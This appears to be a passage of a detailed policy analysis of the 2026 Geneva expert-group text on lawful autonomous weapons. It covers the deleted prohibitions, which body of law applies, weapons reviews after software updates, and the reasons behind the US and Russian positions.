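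None of this banned a new category of weapon. The ICRC proposed such a ban in a new paragraph, 35 bis, covering weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The phrase closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers. This argument is about risk, and existing law lets soldiers attack enemy fighters, so the ban would go further than the law does now. Human Rights Watch also wanted the ban, but told the expert group on 1 September that the ban could wait for negotiations.

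### "It is prohibited" or "must not be used"

On Thursday afternoon Russia proposed replacing "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" in paragraph 31 with "must not be used" at the end of the sentence. According to the United Nations transcript, the Russian delegate said the existing wording did not suit the style of an expert group's report and that he did not want to change the meaning. He wanted similar changes in paragraphs 32 and 33. India sympathised and suggested dropping "in all circumstances", but was flexible. In den Bosch agreed that the change was stylistic.

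The six governments that objected gave overlapping reasons. Switzerland and Austria traced the wording to the convention's preamble, which refers to a principle that "prohibits" certain weapons. Panama added that the convention's title includes the words "prohibitions" and "restrictions". Peru wanted to keep the same construction in all three paragraphs, and Cuba would not accept any wording that weakened the prohibition. Norway conceded that the two versions contained more or less the same instruction. It still wanted the word "prohibition", because the group's task was to supply elements for a future instrument and the two-tier approach needs a recognisable first tier.

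Norway was right that the two wordings hardly differ in force. The phrase "in all circumstances" could matter more, since it rules out excuses such as reprisal for an enemy's crimes. But paragraph 31 concerned weapons that nobody can ever use lawfully, so dropping the phrase there would change very little. The December version of paragraph 32 did not contain the phrase.

The change may matter in practice because of Turkey's reservation that "must" reflects only existing obligations. "It is prohibited" has no particular state as its subject, so readers are slightly less likely to ask whom it binds than with "must not". Even without the change, though, Turkey would probably have made the same reservation in different words.

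Governments that accepted the final text disagree about how clear its prohibitions are. The following week, France told the preparatory committee that the report contained clear prohibitions and confirmed the two-tier approach. Brazil said the clear language on prohibitions had been diluted, and Cuba regretted that the text did not reflect its concerns about the two tiers, according to the United Nations transcript. The disagreement is partly a matter of temperament, but Brazil was also objecting to a specific loss.

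### Effects that nobody can anticipate and limit

Brazil complained that the final version failed to recognise obligations in existing law, "in particular the prohibition of weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited". At the same meeting, the ICRC said a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons had received broad support throughout the group's mandate but had been dropped.

The legal basis is the rule against indiscriminate attacks. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks that strike military targets and civilians without distinction. These include attacks with a weapon that the attacker cannot aim at a specific military target, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. The ICRC's study of customary law lists the same rule as binding on all states. In its August working paper, the ICRC said that paragraph 32 and the clause on predictability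 and reliability together put this rule into practice.

On Thursday the American delegate said his government had consistently raised "technical concerns" about paragraphs 32 and 33 and would have significant edits to both. He also said they overlapped with paragraphs 31 and 34, and asked what had been insufficient about language the group had agreed in earlier years. Russia wanted to attach a passage from the group's 2019 report about considering the risks to civilians and of losing control of a weapon. South Korea liked the passage but thought it belonged elsewhere, because a duty to consider risks is on a different level from a prohibition.

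The American point about overlap is correct. Paragraph 34 allowed states to use autonomous weapons only in accordance with the law, including distinction, proportionality and precautions, so any attack that violated paragraph 32 would also violate paragraph 34. But any attack that violated paragraph 31 would violate paragraph 34 too, and the American delegate was "fine in substance" with paragraph 31, so redundancy cannot have been the whole objection.

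The word "anticipated" is more likely to cause trouble. Article 51 refers to effects that an attacker cannot limit, but it does not list a failure to anticipate them as a separate ground for calling an attack indiscriminate, so a cautious lawyer could read the added word as a new rule. The ICRC answered, according to Tuesday's United Nations transcript, that users must already be able to "anticipate, direct and limit" the effects of their weapons. This is persuasive because the proportionality rule already depends on anticipating harm. The draft would have stayed closer to the treaty if it had prohibited attacks whose effects the attacker could not limit and treated anticipation as part of the proportionality assessment. No delegation is on public record as having proposed that wording.

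Delegations probably removed the prohibition, paragraph 32, on Friday night, after the last public meeting ended. Friday evening's numbering shows that one paragraph had already been removed from the part of the text before the legal reviews. If that had been the prohibition, the paragraph on lawful use, which contained "must", would have moved from 34 to 33. But in Friday's United Nations transcript, Turkey listed 34, and not 33, among the paragraphs containing "must". Turkey's list was incomplete, so this timing is only the simplest reading of the evidence.

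### A swarm in a town

Suppose a commander releases 40 small drones over a town at six in the morning. The drones spend six hours searching for pickup trucks with machine guns mounted on the back, and each can attack once. In tests, the software mistook one civilian pickup in 100 for an armed one, usually because the truck was carrying ladders or pipes.

Paragraph 31 would not prohibit the swarm, because an army could lawfully use it in an empty desert. Paragraph 33 would not prohibit it either, because the commander is aiming at military vehicles. Only paragraph 32 dealt with the problem of using this swarm in this town for this length of time.

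The commander does not know how much traffic to expect. The drones will attack about one civilian pickup by mistake if they inspect 100, and about 15 if the market opens and they inspect 1,500. The harm from each mistake also varies, since a pickup may be alone on a road or parked outside a bakery with a queue. With a range that wide, the commander has not usefully anticipated the effects.

Good traffic data would improve the estimate but would not make the attack lawful. A commander who learns that about 1,000 civilian pickups will pass can anticipate about ten mistaken strikes, but knowing this does not prevent them. The limit of 40 attacks caps the damage, but it does not let the attacker distinguish between military and civilian targets or keep civilian harm in proportion, and the law requires limits that do both.

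Now suppose the commander releases the same swarm for 20 minutes over a bridge that the army has closed to civilians, with a working link to recall it. Perhaps five civilian pickups still cross. The expected number of mistaken strikes falls to 0.05, or an average of one in every 20 such missions. The commander can anticipate and limit the effects, so paragraph 32 would not bar the attack.

Without paragraph 32, a lawyer can still reach the same answers from Article 51 and the proportionality rule. Panama named the prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks among the obligations that the elements cannot override. But the adopted text no longer has a prohibition covering cases that involve neither a weapon that is always unlawful nor an attack deliberately aimed at civilians. Those include most of the difficult cases with autonomous weapons, such as the six-hour swarm.

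### Which law the weapons must obey

Human Rights Watch reports that only humanitarian law is left in the text, which probably overstates how far its scope narrowed. Speaking to the preparatory committee, Brazil used the broader phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", as in den Bosch did, and Ireland used nearly the same words. Three speakers are unlikely to have chosen such similar wording by chance, so the phrase is almost certainly in the adopted text, at least in the paragraph on control and human judgment.

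The phrase was an American proposal. Other delegations discussed it on Tuesday as a compromise between two alternatives.

| Wording | Support on Tuesday | Rules on attacks | Human rights law during war | Human rights law in policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Applicable IHL" | Israel's preference | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| "International law applicable in armed conflict" | Proposed by the United States; backed by Canada; acceptable to the United Kingdom | Covered | Disputed | Not covered |
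| "International law, in particular IHL" | Preferred by Bangladesh, Pakistan, Ukraine, Norway and others | Covered | Covered | Covered on its face |

Israel feared that the broadest wording would bring in obligations from other bodies of law. Bangladesh wanted that wording because the legality of using these weapons can also depend on the law governing the use of force, state responsibility, human rights and international criminal law. Ukraine added the law of the sea, air and space to that list. In a joint statement, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security objected that humanitarian law "either applies or not, it does not apply in particular", and recommended the American phrase.

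That phrase covers more than humanitarian law in the strict sense. A loitering munition that drifts into a neutral country's airspace may violate the law of neutrality, which applies in armed conflict but has little to do with protecting civilians. The joint statement also included various arms control treaties under the phrase.

It is less clear whether the phrase covers human rights law. Norway understood it to include human rights law to the extent that it applies in armed conflict. The International Court of Justice has held that human rights treaties do not cease to apply in war, but the United States and Israel have long disputed how far those treaties apply abroad or in occupied territory. Each government can read the phrase in line with its existing position, which is probably why so many could accept it.

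The adopted wording clearly no longer covers policing outside war. A government could follow every element of it and still break human rights law by, for example, putting an automatic gun on a border fence, set to fire at anyone who climbs over. In war, soldiers may shoot an enemy combatant who poses no immediate threat, but police may use lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC thinks autonomous weapons aimed at people would be unlikely to meet that policing standard, and it gives their possible spread to police forces as one reason for banning them.

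The narrowing has less effect than this example suggests. The convention applies only to armed conflicts and excludes riots and other internal disturbances, so a protocol under it would not have governed the border gun anyway. Human rights treaties bind their parties whatever the expert group wrote. Campaigners mainly lost a reminder that other law exists, and an argument for including human rights rules when negotiations begin. The text may also be inconsistent, because on Thursday the paragraph on legal reviews still referred to weapons whose use "international law" would prohibit, without limiting the phrase to armed conflict.

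Russia wanted broader wording in one place, paragraph 27. In den Bosch had cut that paragraph's statement that humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used", because some rules concern only specific weapons. The American delegate gave mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons as examples, and offered to say that the law "includes rules" that apply whatever technology an attacker uses. Russia replied that technology affects how the law applies, but not whether it applies. These positions are compatible, because the rule against attacking civilians applies to any weapon, while the rules on mines cover only mines and similar devices.

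### Ethics and the commander

The December measure on a responsible chain of command also called on states to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations". Panama, Cuba and Ireland regretted that the adopted text no longer mentioned ethics.

Giving due regard to something means considering it seriously without being bound by it. Suppose a militia posts armed 12-year-olds as lookouts. A child who takes a direct part in fighting can be a lawful target, but a soldier who sees the child's face may hold fire and find another way round. A munition set to attack people carrying rifles would not hold fire. Due regard for ethics would have required someone in the chain of command to think about this before the launch. The commander might then exclude the lookouts' street, choose a different target profile, or send soldiers instead, but could also launch anyway.

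The best argument for the clause is that the law sets only a minimum, and armed forces often hold their own troops to a higher standard. Soldiers who choose targets exercise some of that restraint on the spot, but people can exercise it only in advance if a weapon makes the choice.

Israel objected on Tuesday that the measure mixed too many concepts by combining legal and ethical assessment with the chain of command. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, but a separate sub-paragraph would have fixed it. More seriously, the convention's 128 parties do not share one code of ethics, and nobody could check whether a commander had given ethics enough thought. Ethics can also favour using these weapons. Russia told the preparatory committee that they have big advantages and can significantly reduce the negative effects of their use, and an officer who believed that might feel morally obliged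 to use them.

### The Martens clause

The December text had a second link to morality, in a much older passage. It stated that where no treaty applies, civilians and combatants remain protected by principles derived from custom, from "the principles of humanity" and from "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers call this the Martens clause, after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference, where governments first adopted it. The convention's preamble repeats it.

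The ethics reference in the chain-of-command measure would have required a commander to consider ethics when deciding whether to launch. The Martens clause, by contrast, prevents a government from arguing that whatever no treaty forbids is allowed. Lawyers disagree about how much more it does. Some read it only as a reminder that customary law still binds states, while others hold that public conscience can itself make a weapon unlawful. On the wider reading, a campaigner could cite the General Assembly's 164 votes as evidence of public conscience. The International Court of Justice, in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, praised the clause as an effective response to rapid changes in military technology but did not find a complete ban on those weapons in existing law. That makes it difficult to derive a ban on autonomous weapons from the clause alone.

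The Martens clause very probably stayed in the text. It was the last of five general paragraphs in December, and Thursday's draft also had five paragraphs between the characterisation and the prohibitions. If the order stayed the same, the clause was paragraph 30, which passed that afternoon without objection. No government has since said it is missing. The United States and Russia could easily accept it because they had already accepted it in the preamble.

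It is not certain that either passage would have protected the young lookouts. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would have protected them, because it turns an ethical concern into a rule about target profiles that a lawyer can check before launch. The ban would also prohibit attacks on adult fighters that are lawful today, which is a large part of why governments had not agreed to it.

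## Design, manufacture, transfer and review after changes

By the time a lawyer can check a weapon's target profile before launch, engineers have largely settled what the weapon can recognise. A commander still chooses where and when to launch a drone, but nobody can recall it if its designers left out a radio link, and orders in the field cannot correct the fault if they trained it on too few pictures of ambulances. An army that discovers such a fault in wartime can only leave the weapon in storage or use it anyway.

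Governments make many of these choices when they buy weapons. In a notice for a March side event, published by UNODA (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute described procurement as the phase in which officials conduct legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. If a ministry receives a rule after signing the contract, the weapon may have to be rebuilt.

The opposing view is that the law of armed conflict mainly governs what people do in war. A stored drone has harmed nobody, and the same drone may be lawful to use in one attack and unlawful in the next. Russia told the committee preparing the Review Conference that existing law applies in full and that it saw no convincing case for additional preventive restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript. Software that distinguishes a lorry from a tank also has civilian uses, and India warned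 the committee that future rules should not impede legitimate research, development and peaceful uses, or stigmatise new technology.

The law has never applied only on the battlefield, though. Pakistan pointed out on 3 September that the first of the group's 2019 principles already covered the development of these weapons as well as their use. The December text also said that humanitarian law "applies fully to the development and use" of them, and the paragraph in the same position passed without objection on Thursday. Governments therefore disagreed more about how much to write down than about whether the law covers development.

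### Making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons

The December text of the GGE on LAWS said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law. States could keep or obtain the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures, but had to destroy those weapons afterwards. The landmine treaty has a similar exception for training deminers.

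A ban on use alone would still let a government build weapons it could not lawfully use and sell them to a country more willing to use them. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers forbids transferring them as well as using them, but it does not forbid making them.

By the last week, even governments that liked the paragraph saw problems in it. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine asked on Wednesday whether the paragraph was meant to match the "never under any circumstances" obligations in treaties on weapons of mass destruction. Ukraine said that if it was, the group should copy the treaties' wording, because otherwise it was creating another standard with uncertain limits. Japan wanted more discussion of how the paragraph would work for autonomous weapons in particular. Australia could accept it if later negotiators set out the exceptions for countermeasures, which suggests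 that the draft no longer contained those exceptions.

Japan's concern is serious. Inspectors can identify a chemical weapon by its contents, but the lawful use of an autonomous weapon may depend on software that its owner can replace overnight. A manufacturer could export acceptable hardware and leave the buyer to install the software.

In den Bosch withdrew the paragraph on Thursday morning because neither "shall" nor "should" would work. According to the United Nations transcript, he did not say which existing obligations "should" might weaken. Two candidates are the ban on transferring blinding lasers and the Arms Trade Treaty, whose parties may not authorise exports of arms that they know the buyer will use to attack civilians. "Should" would have put less at risk on manufacture, because no general treaty forbids making every weapon that would be unlawful to use.

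He might have kept the paragraph by using his wording for legal reviews in the same draft, under which states "must" act in accordance with their obligations. That would have protected existing duties but left a state with no such duty free to manufacture the weapons. New Zealand thought the text could still capture the main substance without being too prescriptive. The delegate from the University of Nottingham suggested that states "should refrain" from making or transferring at least the weapons whose use is prohibited.

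Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion that morning. In the afternoon Germany said it "deeply" regretted the deletion and put on record that it still considered these issues an integral part of future negotiations, according to the United Nations transcript. Chile also recorded its concern, and Cuba said most of the room had supported the paragraph. The Philippines regretted the loss but supported the chair's decision. Ireland said it could accept the deletion on the understanding that the elements were not exhaustive and that negotiators could bring the paragraph back. None of these governments made restoring the paragraph a condition for joining the consensus.

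### Lawful weapons in the wrong hands

The manufacturing paragraph would not have covered the theft or resale of an ordinary autonomous weapon. A drone that an army can lawfully use against tanks would fall outside such a ban even if a militia stole it and set it to attack buses. The ICRC warned in August that states and armed groups might acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons designed to attack people, and that such weapons could spread to criminals and terrorists.

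Armenia regretted on Thursday that the draft did not address the risks of transfer and diversion, in which weapons reach people the supplier did not intend to have them. That afternoon, India proposed adding a measure to paragraph 44, on national measures, to "prevent diversion, theft or illicit acquisition" of the weapons. Earlier in the same speech, India had backed Russia's request to change "should" to "are encouraged to" at the head of that paragraph, which would have weakened India's own addition.

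India believed that nobody objected to the idea, and the chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations to think about it. None of the public accounts of the adopted text mentions such a clause, but they are summaries and could have omitted a short addition to a list.

### The rules at the drawing board

In December, the design paragraph was a single sentence: the prohibitions, requirements and measures in the text "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use" of the weapons. One of those measures was that people could deactivate a weapon in time, so a development team would have had to consider a recall link or a self-destruct mechanism at the outset, when adding one is cheap.

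The version that delegations discussed on Wednesday also mentioned "other possible measures", which Spain thought made the text too open-ended. In den Bosch responded in Thursday's draft by referring to specific paragraphs. Brazil welcomed the change and called design the most critical phase for making sure people later comply with the rules.

Russia still wanted to strike the whole paragraph as redundant. Its delegate said it went without saying that states take the group's understandings into account nationally, and he did not see why the text should single out those of the past three years. The group had also reached understandings in 2018, 2019 and 2023. Russia offered the passage from the 2019 report that it wanted added to paragraph 32. Under it, those who design, develop, test and deploy the weapons must consider the risk of civilian casualties and precautions to reduce it. They should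 also consider other risks as appropriate, including unintended engagements, loss of control, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists.

Despite the dispute over them, the design paragraph and the 2019 passage are similar, since both only ask developers to consider something. South Korea proposed replacing the design paragraph with the 2019 passage because the latter is more concrete about what can go wrong and dealt with India's worry about proliferation. But the 2019 passage is not connected to the measures on human control. A team could note that losing control of a drone is a risk, judge the risk small, and leave out the recall link without asking what the operator would need.

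Brazil denied that the paragraph was redundant, saying its content appeared nowhere else in the text. Pakistan and Austria were less concerned about redundancy, and Pakistan said delegations could accept some repetition if there was any. Mexico wanted to extend the paragraph to the study of weapons, before development begins. Russia could have replied that repetition is not always harmless, because lawyers tend to assume a separate clause adds something, but its delegate had also insisted that states already do what the clause called for.

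In den Bosch mentioned a proposal to put the design language into paragraph 32 instead. Delegations later dropped the prohibition in that paragraph too, so the move would probably not have saved the design language.

### Who must review a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers usually do this with engineers, military officers and sometimes doctors. They can approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with limits, such as a ban on using it in towns. A state that buys a weapon abroad has to make its own determination, and no state has to publish the result.

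The duty binds the protocol's parties, a majority of states that includes Russia, France and the United Kingdom. Stop Killer Robots (2026) cited the duty in March when it argued that weapons reviews are already a legal obligation. The United States is not a party but has reviewed new weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. Ukraine observed that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none. It saw weapons reviews as an emerging international standard that the text could help develop.

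Turkey, which is also outside the protocol, objected that the words "study, development, acquisition or adoption" were treaty language. It also said on Thursday that it could not work with "must" without the qualifier "as appropriate", which had been removed from the paragraph. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the fifth of the eleven principles that the group adopted by consensus in 2019 uses the same four nouns and also contains "must". That principle opens by referring to states' obligations under international law, so governments outside the protocol could accept it without taking on a new duty.

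Switzerland and the United Kingdom cited that principle as a guide. Panama thought the draft's similar opening already met the objection, and India asked only to insert "existing" before "obligations". The duty to review new weapons remained, in this conditional form.

### Review after a change

Paragraph 38(b) went further than the words of Article 36. Under the December version, states should ensure the review of any further development or modification with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Weapons have always changed in service, but a software update alone can substantially change how an autonomous weapon behaves.

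The American delegate said on Thursday that his government could not accept 38(b). Russia called a sub-paragraph of 38 redundant and wanted to delete it. The automatic transcript omits the letter, but Russia almost certainly meant (b), because some delegations had argued that it repeated (a). Ukraine had rejected that argument the day before, saying that (a) dealt with new weapons and (b) with changes to existing ones. Peru, Spain, Panama and Mexico also wanted to keep (b).

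The United Kingdom supported reviewing modified weapons but found the clause badly drafted. The clause would have reviewers check whether the *modification* complied with humanitarian law, but code is neither lawful nor unlawful in itself. The review should establish whether people can still use the modified weapon lawfully. The British delegate also noted that (a) referred to international law and (b) only to humanitarian law. On Wednesday she had asked that a "material" impact trigger the review, a standard more familiar to legal reviewers. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed "continued compliance with international law", which would have resolved most of these problems.

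The United States may have objected more to what would trigger a new review than to the principle of requiring one. Brazil recalled that the United States had earlier suggested alternative wording for (b), and thought a reference to substantial changes in the circumstances of lawful use might offer a way forward. Under that wording, an update that made a drone unsafe near civilian traffic would need a new review, but one that only made it recognise tanks faster would not. However, someone would still have to examine the update to find out which kind it was.

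A broad trigger for review also has a practical drawback. If a full review takes 13 weeks and engineers issue an update every two weeks, the drone will have had six more updates by the time the review ends. A narrow trigger can miss cumulative change, because ten minor updates can each pass as insignificant but together produce a different weapon.

France and Ireland confirmed the following week that the adopted text does not provide for legal reviews of modified systems. The United States listed "when and how modifications of the systems should be reviewed" among the questions that needed more time.

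### An update for a drone in service

Suppose an army's lawyers approved a drone for attacks on tanks, and the manufacturer then sends a software update that lets the drone recognise eight-wheeled troop carriers as well. Some armies build armoured ambulances, which the law protects, on the same hull. The lawyers had little reason to consider ambulances in their original review.

The table compares what the lost clauses would have asked of the people involved with what applies now. The middle column describes political commitments.

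| Who | Under the lost clauses | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry and manufacturer | Take the prohibitions and control measures into account while developing the update | Follow national rules and the contract; the text still recommends testing and measures against bias |
| Government lawyers | Review the change, because it affects which targets the drone identifies | Review it if Article 36 binds the state and the updated drone counts as new, or if national policy requires a review |
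| Exporting government | Withhold the drone only if nobody could use it lawfully | Apply national export law and any arms treaties it has joined |
| Commander | Follow the law on attacks | Follow the law on attacks |

The manufacturing paragraph would have made no difference here, because an army could still use the updated drone lawfully where there were no ambulances. The design paragraph would have given the ministry a reason to ask that the training data include pictures of ambulances and that commanders be able to switch off the new category. The text addressed states, so the ministry would have had to pass these demands on to the company. The International Humanitarian Law Youth Initiative, an observer, reminded delegates on Wednesday that private designers and programmers may also bear individual responsibility if their conduct meets the legal standard for it.

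The loss of review after modification matters most in this case. Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon but does not define the word. The ICRC has long advised states to treat a weapon as new if a modification alters its function, and recognising another class of target seems to qualify. A French or Russian lawyer who followed that advice would review the update before any unit installed it, but one who did not could argue that the army had bought the drone years ago and already reviewed it. On the Turkish government's reading, neither the protocol nor the adopted text would require Turkey to conduct any review.

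If nobody reviews the update, the commander may be the first person to consider the ambulances. The commander still has a duty to verify targets, but cannot retrain the software in the field and may not know that the update added a category.

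## Why Washington and Moscow wanted similar cuts

On 3 September, the clause on reviewing modified weapons seems to have been the only passage that both the United States and Russia publicly asked to delete. Both wanted weaker commitments in much of the text, but Washington argued mostly about what the law already requires, while Moscow argued mostly about who should decide how to carry it out.

### The American case

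The American delegate said that morning that the text had to state correctly anything it presented as a legal principle and make clear where it went beyond the law. He added that the conversation was delicate because the governments in the room belonged to different treaties and held different legal views, according to the United Nations transcript.

In the afternoon he applied this rule to the word "must". His delegation had kept "must" where it thought the text reflected a current legal obligation, and it did not think the paragraph on handling incidents did. He proposed "need to" instead. The paragraph would still have called for internal mechanisms to deal with incidents, without implying that the law already required them.

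He raised his concern about treaty membership over paragraph 45, under which states were to prevent and suppress violations of international law. He wanted the paragraph to cover only violations of a state's own obligations. He said someone in the United States might, in theory, breach an obligation that bound another country but not the United States, and he doubted that American authorities would have jurisdiction.

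He also wanted the measures on understanding weapons and reducing bias tied explicitly to compliance with humanitarian law. According to the United Nations transcript, his delegation was comfortable with most of the concepts but saw no "clear nexus" to such compliance. That link would have limited what the measures could require. A government that tests a weapon to comply with the law can stop once it has enough evidence of compliance. A free-standing duty to test has no such end point, and critics could hold a government to it even if nobody alleged an unlawful attack.

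Other governments accepted parts of the American argument. The United Kingdom and South Korea backed the wording "need to", and Pakistan and Ireland were open to tying the measures to compliance. The American concern about legal accuracy was therefore more than a pretext, though it does not explain everything the delegation requested.

### The Russian case

The following week, Russia argued to the committee preparing the Review Conference that existing law applies in full, that nobody had shown a need for new preventive restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. It also said that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm war does.

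The delegate did not explain how they would reduce it. Supporters of these weapons usually argue that good sensors can be more precise than a frightened soldier, and that software can call off an attack at the last moment. If they are right, a restriction could lead to more deaths. But these benefits depend on the weapon working as intended, which is also a good reason to want clauses on testing and reliability.

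On 3 September Russia objected to "should" in the paragraph on national measures and to "must" in the one on incidents. Both times it said these were matters for each government to decide at home. Russia did not make the American argument that the verb misstated the law.

Russia also asked to remove "rules of engagement" from a list of examples. Its delegate said that Russian forces do not use the concept but have other documents under another name, and that the term belongs more to Western practice. In den Bosch replied that the words "for example" already meant that not every state needed such rules, and that an overwhelming majority in the room had them. South Korea suggested "rules or guidelines", but the paragraph remained unresolved. The change would have made almost no practical difference, so Russia's persistence suggests that it objected to the Western term itself.

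Russia's resistance to rules on autonomous weapons is partly a general resistance to new rules, since it made much the same argument about weapons that have nothing to do with AI. At the preparatory committee, some delegations wanted the convention to address the use of explosive weapons in populated areas. Russia replied that existing law was sufficient, doubted that the subject fell within the convention's mandate, and opposed both new norms and separate expert work, according to the United Nations transcript. It wanted the conference to discuss new subjects only if the proposals already had consensus.

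The ICRC disputes the two governments' shared premise. It holds that humanitarian law does not sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

### American rules at home

The American military has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The Pentagon rewrote it in January 2023 as Directive 3000.09, which calls for weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target.

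Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

Several provisions of the directive resemble those that delegations cut from the Geneva text, according to 谭, citing the Washington Post. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, under which AI should be "traceable" and "reliable". In Geneva, however, the American delegation opposed "traceable" and wanted "reliable" only in the clause on testing.

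A government can have reason to oppose wording in an international text that it uses in its own directive. It can rewrite the directive whenever it likes, but it cannot change the international text alone, and other governments can cite that text against it.

In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. The deadline fell between 30 August and 28 September, depending on the day he signed, so the Pentagon was probably revising its policy while its representatives negotiated in Geneva. That would have been a good reason to avoid detailed commitments on human judgment, although no official has publicly given it. The government had not published a new version by late September, and there was apparently still no news of one in early December.

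Americans were also arguing about who and what such a policy should cover. In July, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and recommended updating the existing definitions.

The human judgment rule may not have stayed in force throughout this period. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January 2026 Pentagon memo, which called for faster adoption of AI to achieve "Military AI Dominance", "apparently removed" the rule. But Trump ordered an update of the directive in June, which he is unlikely to have done if the memo had already replaced it. More likely, the memo changed the Pentagon's priorities and left the directive formally in place.

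### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over who may set limits on the use of AI beyond those in the law. Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon but declined to let it use Anthropic's products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected those limits. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and quickly signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to allow "any lawful use" of its products, a condition that Human Rights Watch describes as a new government requirement.

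Three days later the expert group opened its March session, where the United States rejected the term "human control". The American position followed the same logic as "any lawful use", which is that the law sets the limits on what the military may do, and neither a supplier nor a group of diplomats should add to them.

The United States had objected in Geneva before the dispute began, but the similarity suggests that the delegation's legal argument reflected what its superiors wanted. A contract that allows "any lawful use" also makes the content of the law more important. If the law is vague about how much checking a machine's targets need, the contract is vague about it too.

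### Weapons in use and on order

Campaigners and reporters often attribute the cuts to a desire for military advantage. The United States and Russia make and use many weapons, and may not want rules for a kind they expect to need.

There is plenty of evidence of US ambition. *Under new management* (Williams 2026) reported at the start of July that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September, less than four weeks after the agreement in Geneva, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone operations together, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026). It would be the 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), one of the headquarters that run American military operations in a region of the world or for a function such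 as cyber warfare. An internal memo of 30 November set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026).

The command's name may suggest more autonomy than its forces will have, since people still pilot many military drones remotely. But a government building a headquarters around these systems has an obvious interest in staying free to decide how to use them.

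Russia's interest comes mainly from its war in Ukraine. Both armies jam radio signals, so both benefit from drones that can complete an attack without an operator. The Straits Times reports that armed forces have used semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supports limits on these weapons, pointed to media reports of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. That account warrants some caution because Ukraine is at war with Russia.

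Ukraine is the best evidence that military advantage does not explain everything. It depends on drones at least as much as Russia does, yet on 3 September its delegate supported the chair's draft, promised to propose only minor edits, and urged others to avoid unnecessary changes. France, Germany and South Korea, which also have large arms industries, could accept the draft too. Ukraine may have thought that a non-binding text would do it little harm and might embarrass Russia. Whatever its reasons, its need for these weapons did not stop it from accepting the clauses that Washington and Moscow wanted to cut.

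A milder version of the argument is that UN negotiations on binding rules risk becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes this warning from Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under President Biden. A treaty that the main users of these weapons ignore would protect few people. But the September text was not a treaty, and most of the disputed measures were requests that governments test, understand and review their weapons, which Pentagon policy already required in some form.

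### The United Nations and control over AI

Another explanation is that both governments dislike international oversight of AI. UN votes in late 2025 support this, particularly for the United States.

On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on two resolutions about military AI. It approved the first, a general one, by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The committee approved the second, on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Washington and Moscow also opposed it, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025).

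The general resolution only encouraged governments to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and provided for a three-day meeting in 2026 to exchange views. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, but it objected that this one "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global regime with central control over a critical technology. Klare connects the change with Trump's aim of winning a "race" for global dominance in AI. NV reports that in September 2026 Trump again spoke against tighter controls on AI and warned the world not to "kill the golden goose".

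The same five governments and Belarus opposed the December resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia had also opposed the previous year's resolution, while Washington's opposition was new.

The American shift probably reflects a dislike of international commitments in general, not just of the UN. Since 2023 governments have also discussed military AI outside the UN, at a series of summits known as REAIM. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a non-binding document at the 2024 summit in Seoul. CIGI reports that only 35 of the 85 countries taking part signed its successor, *Pathways to Action*. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

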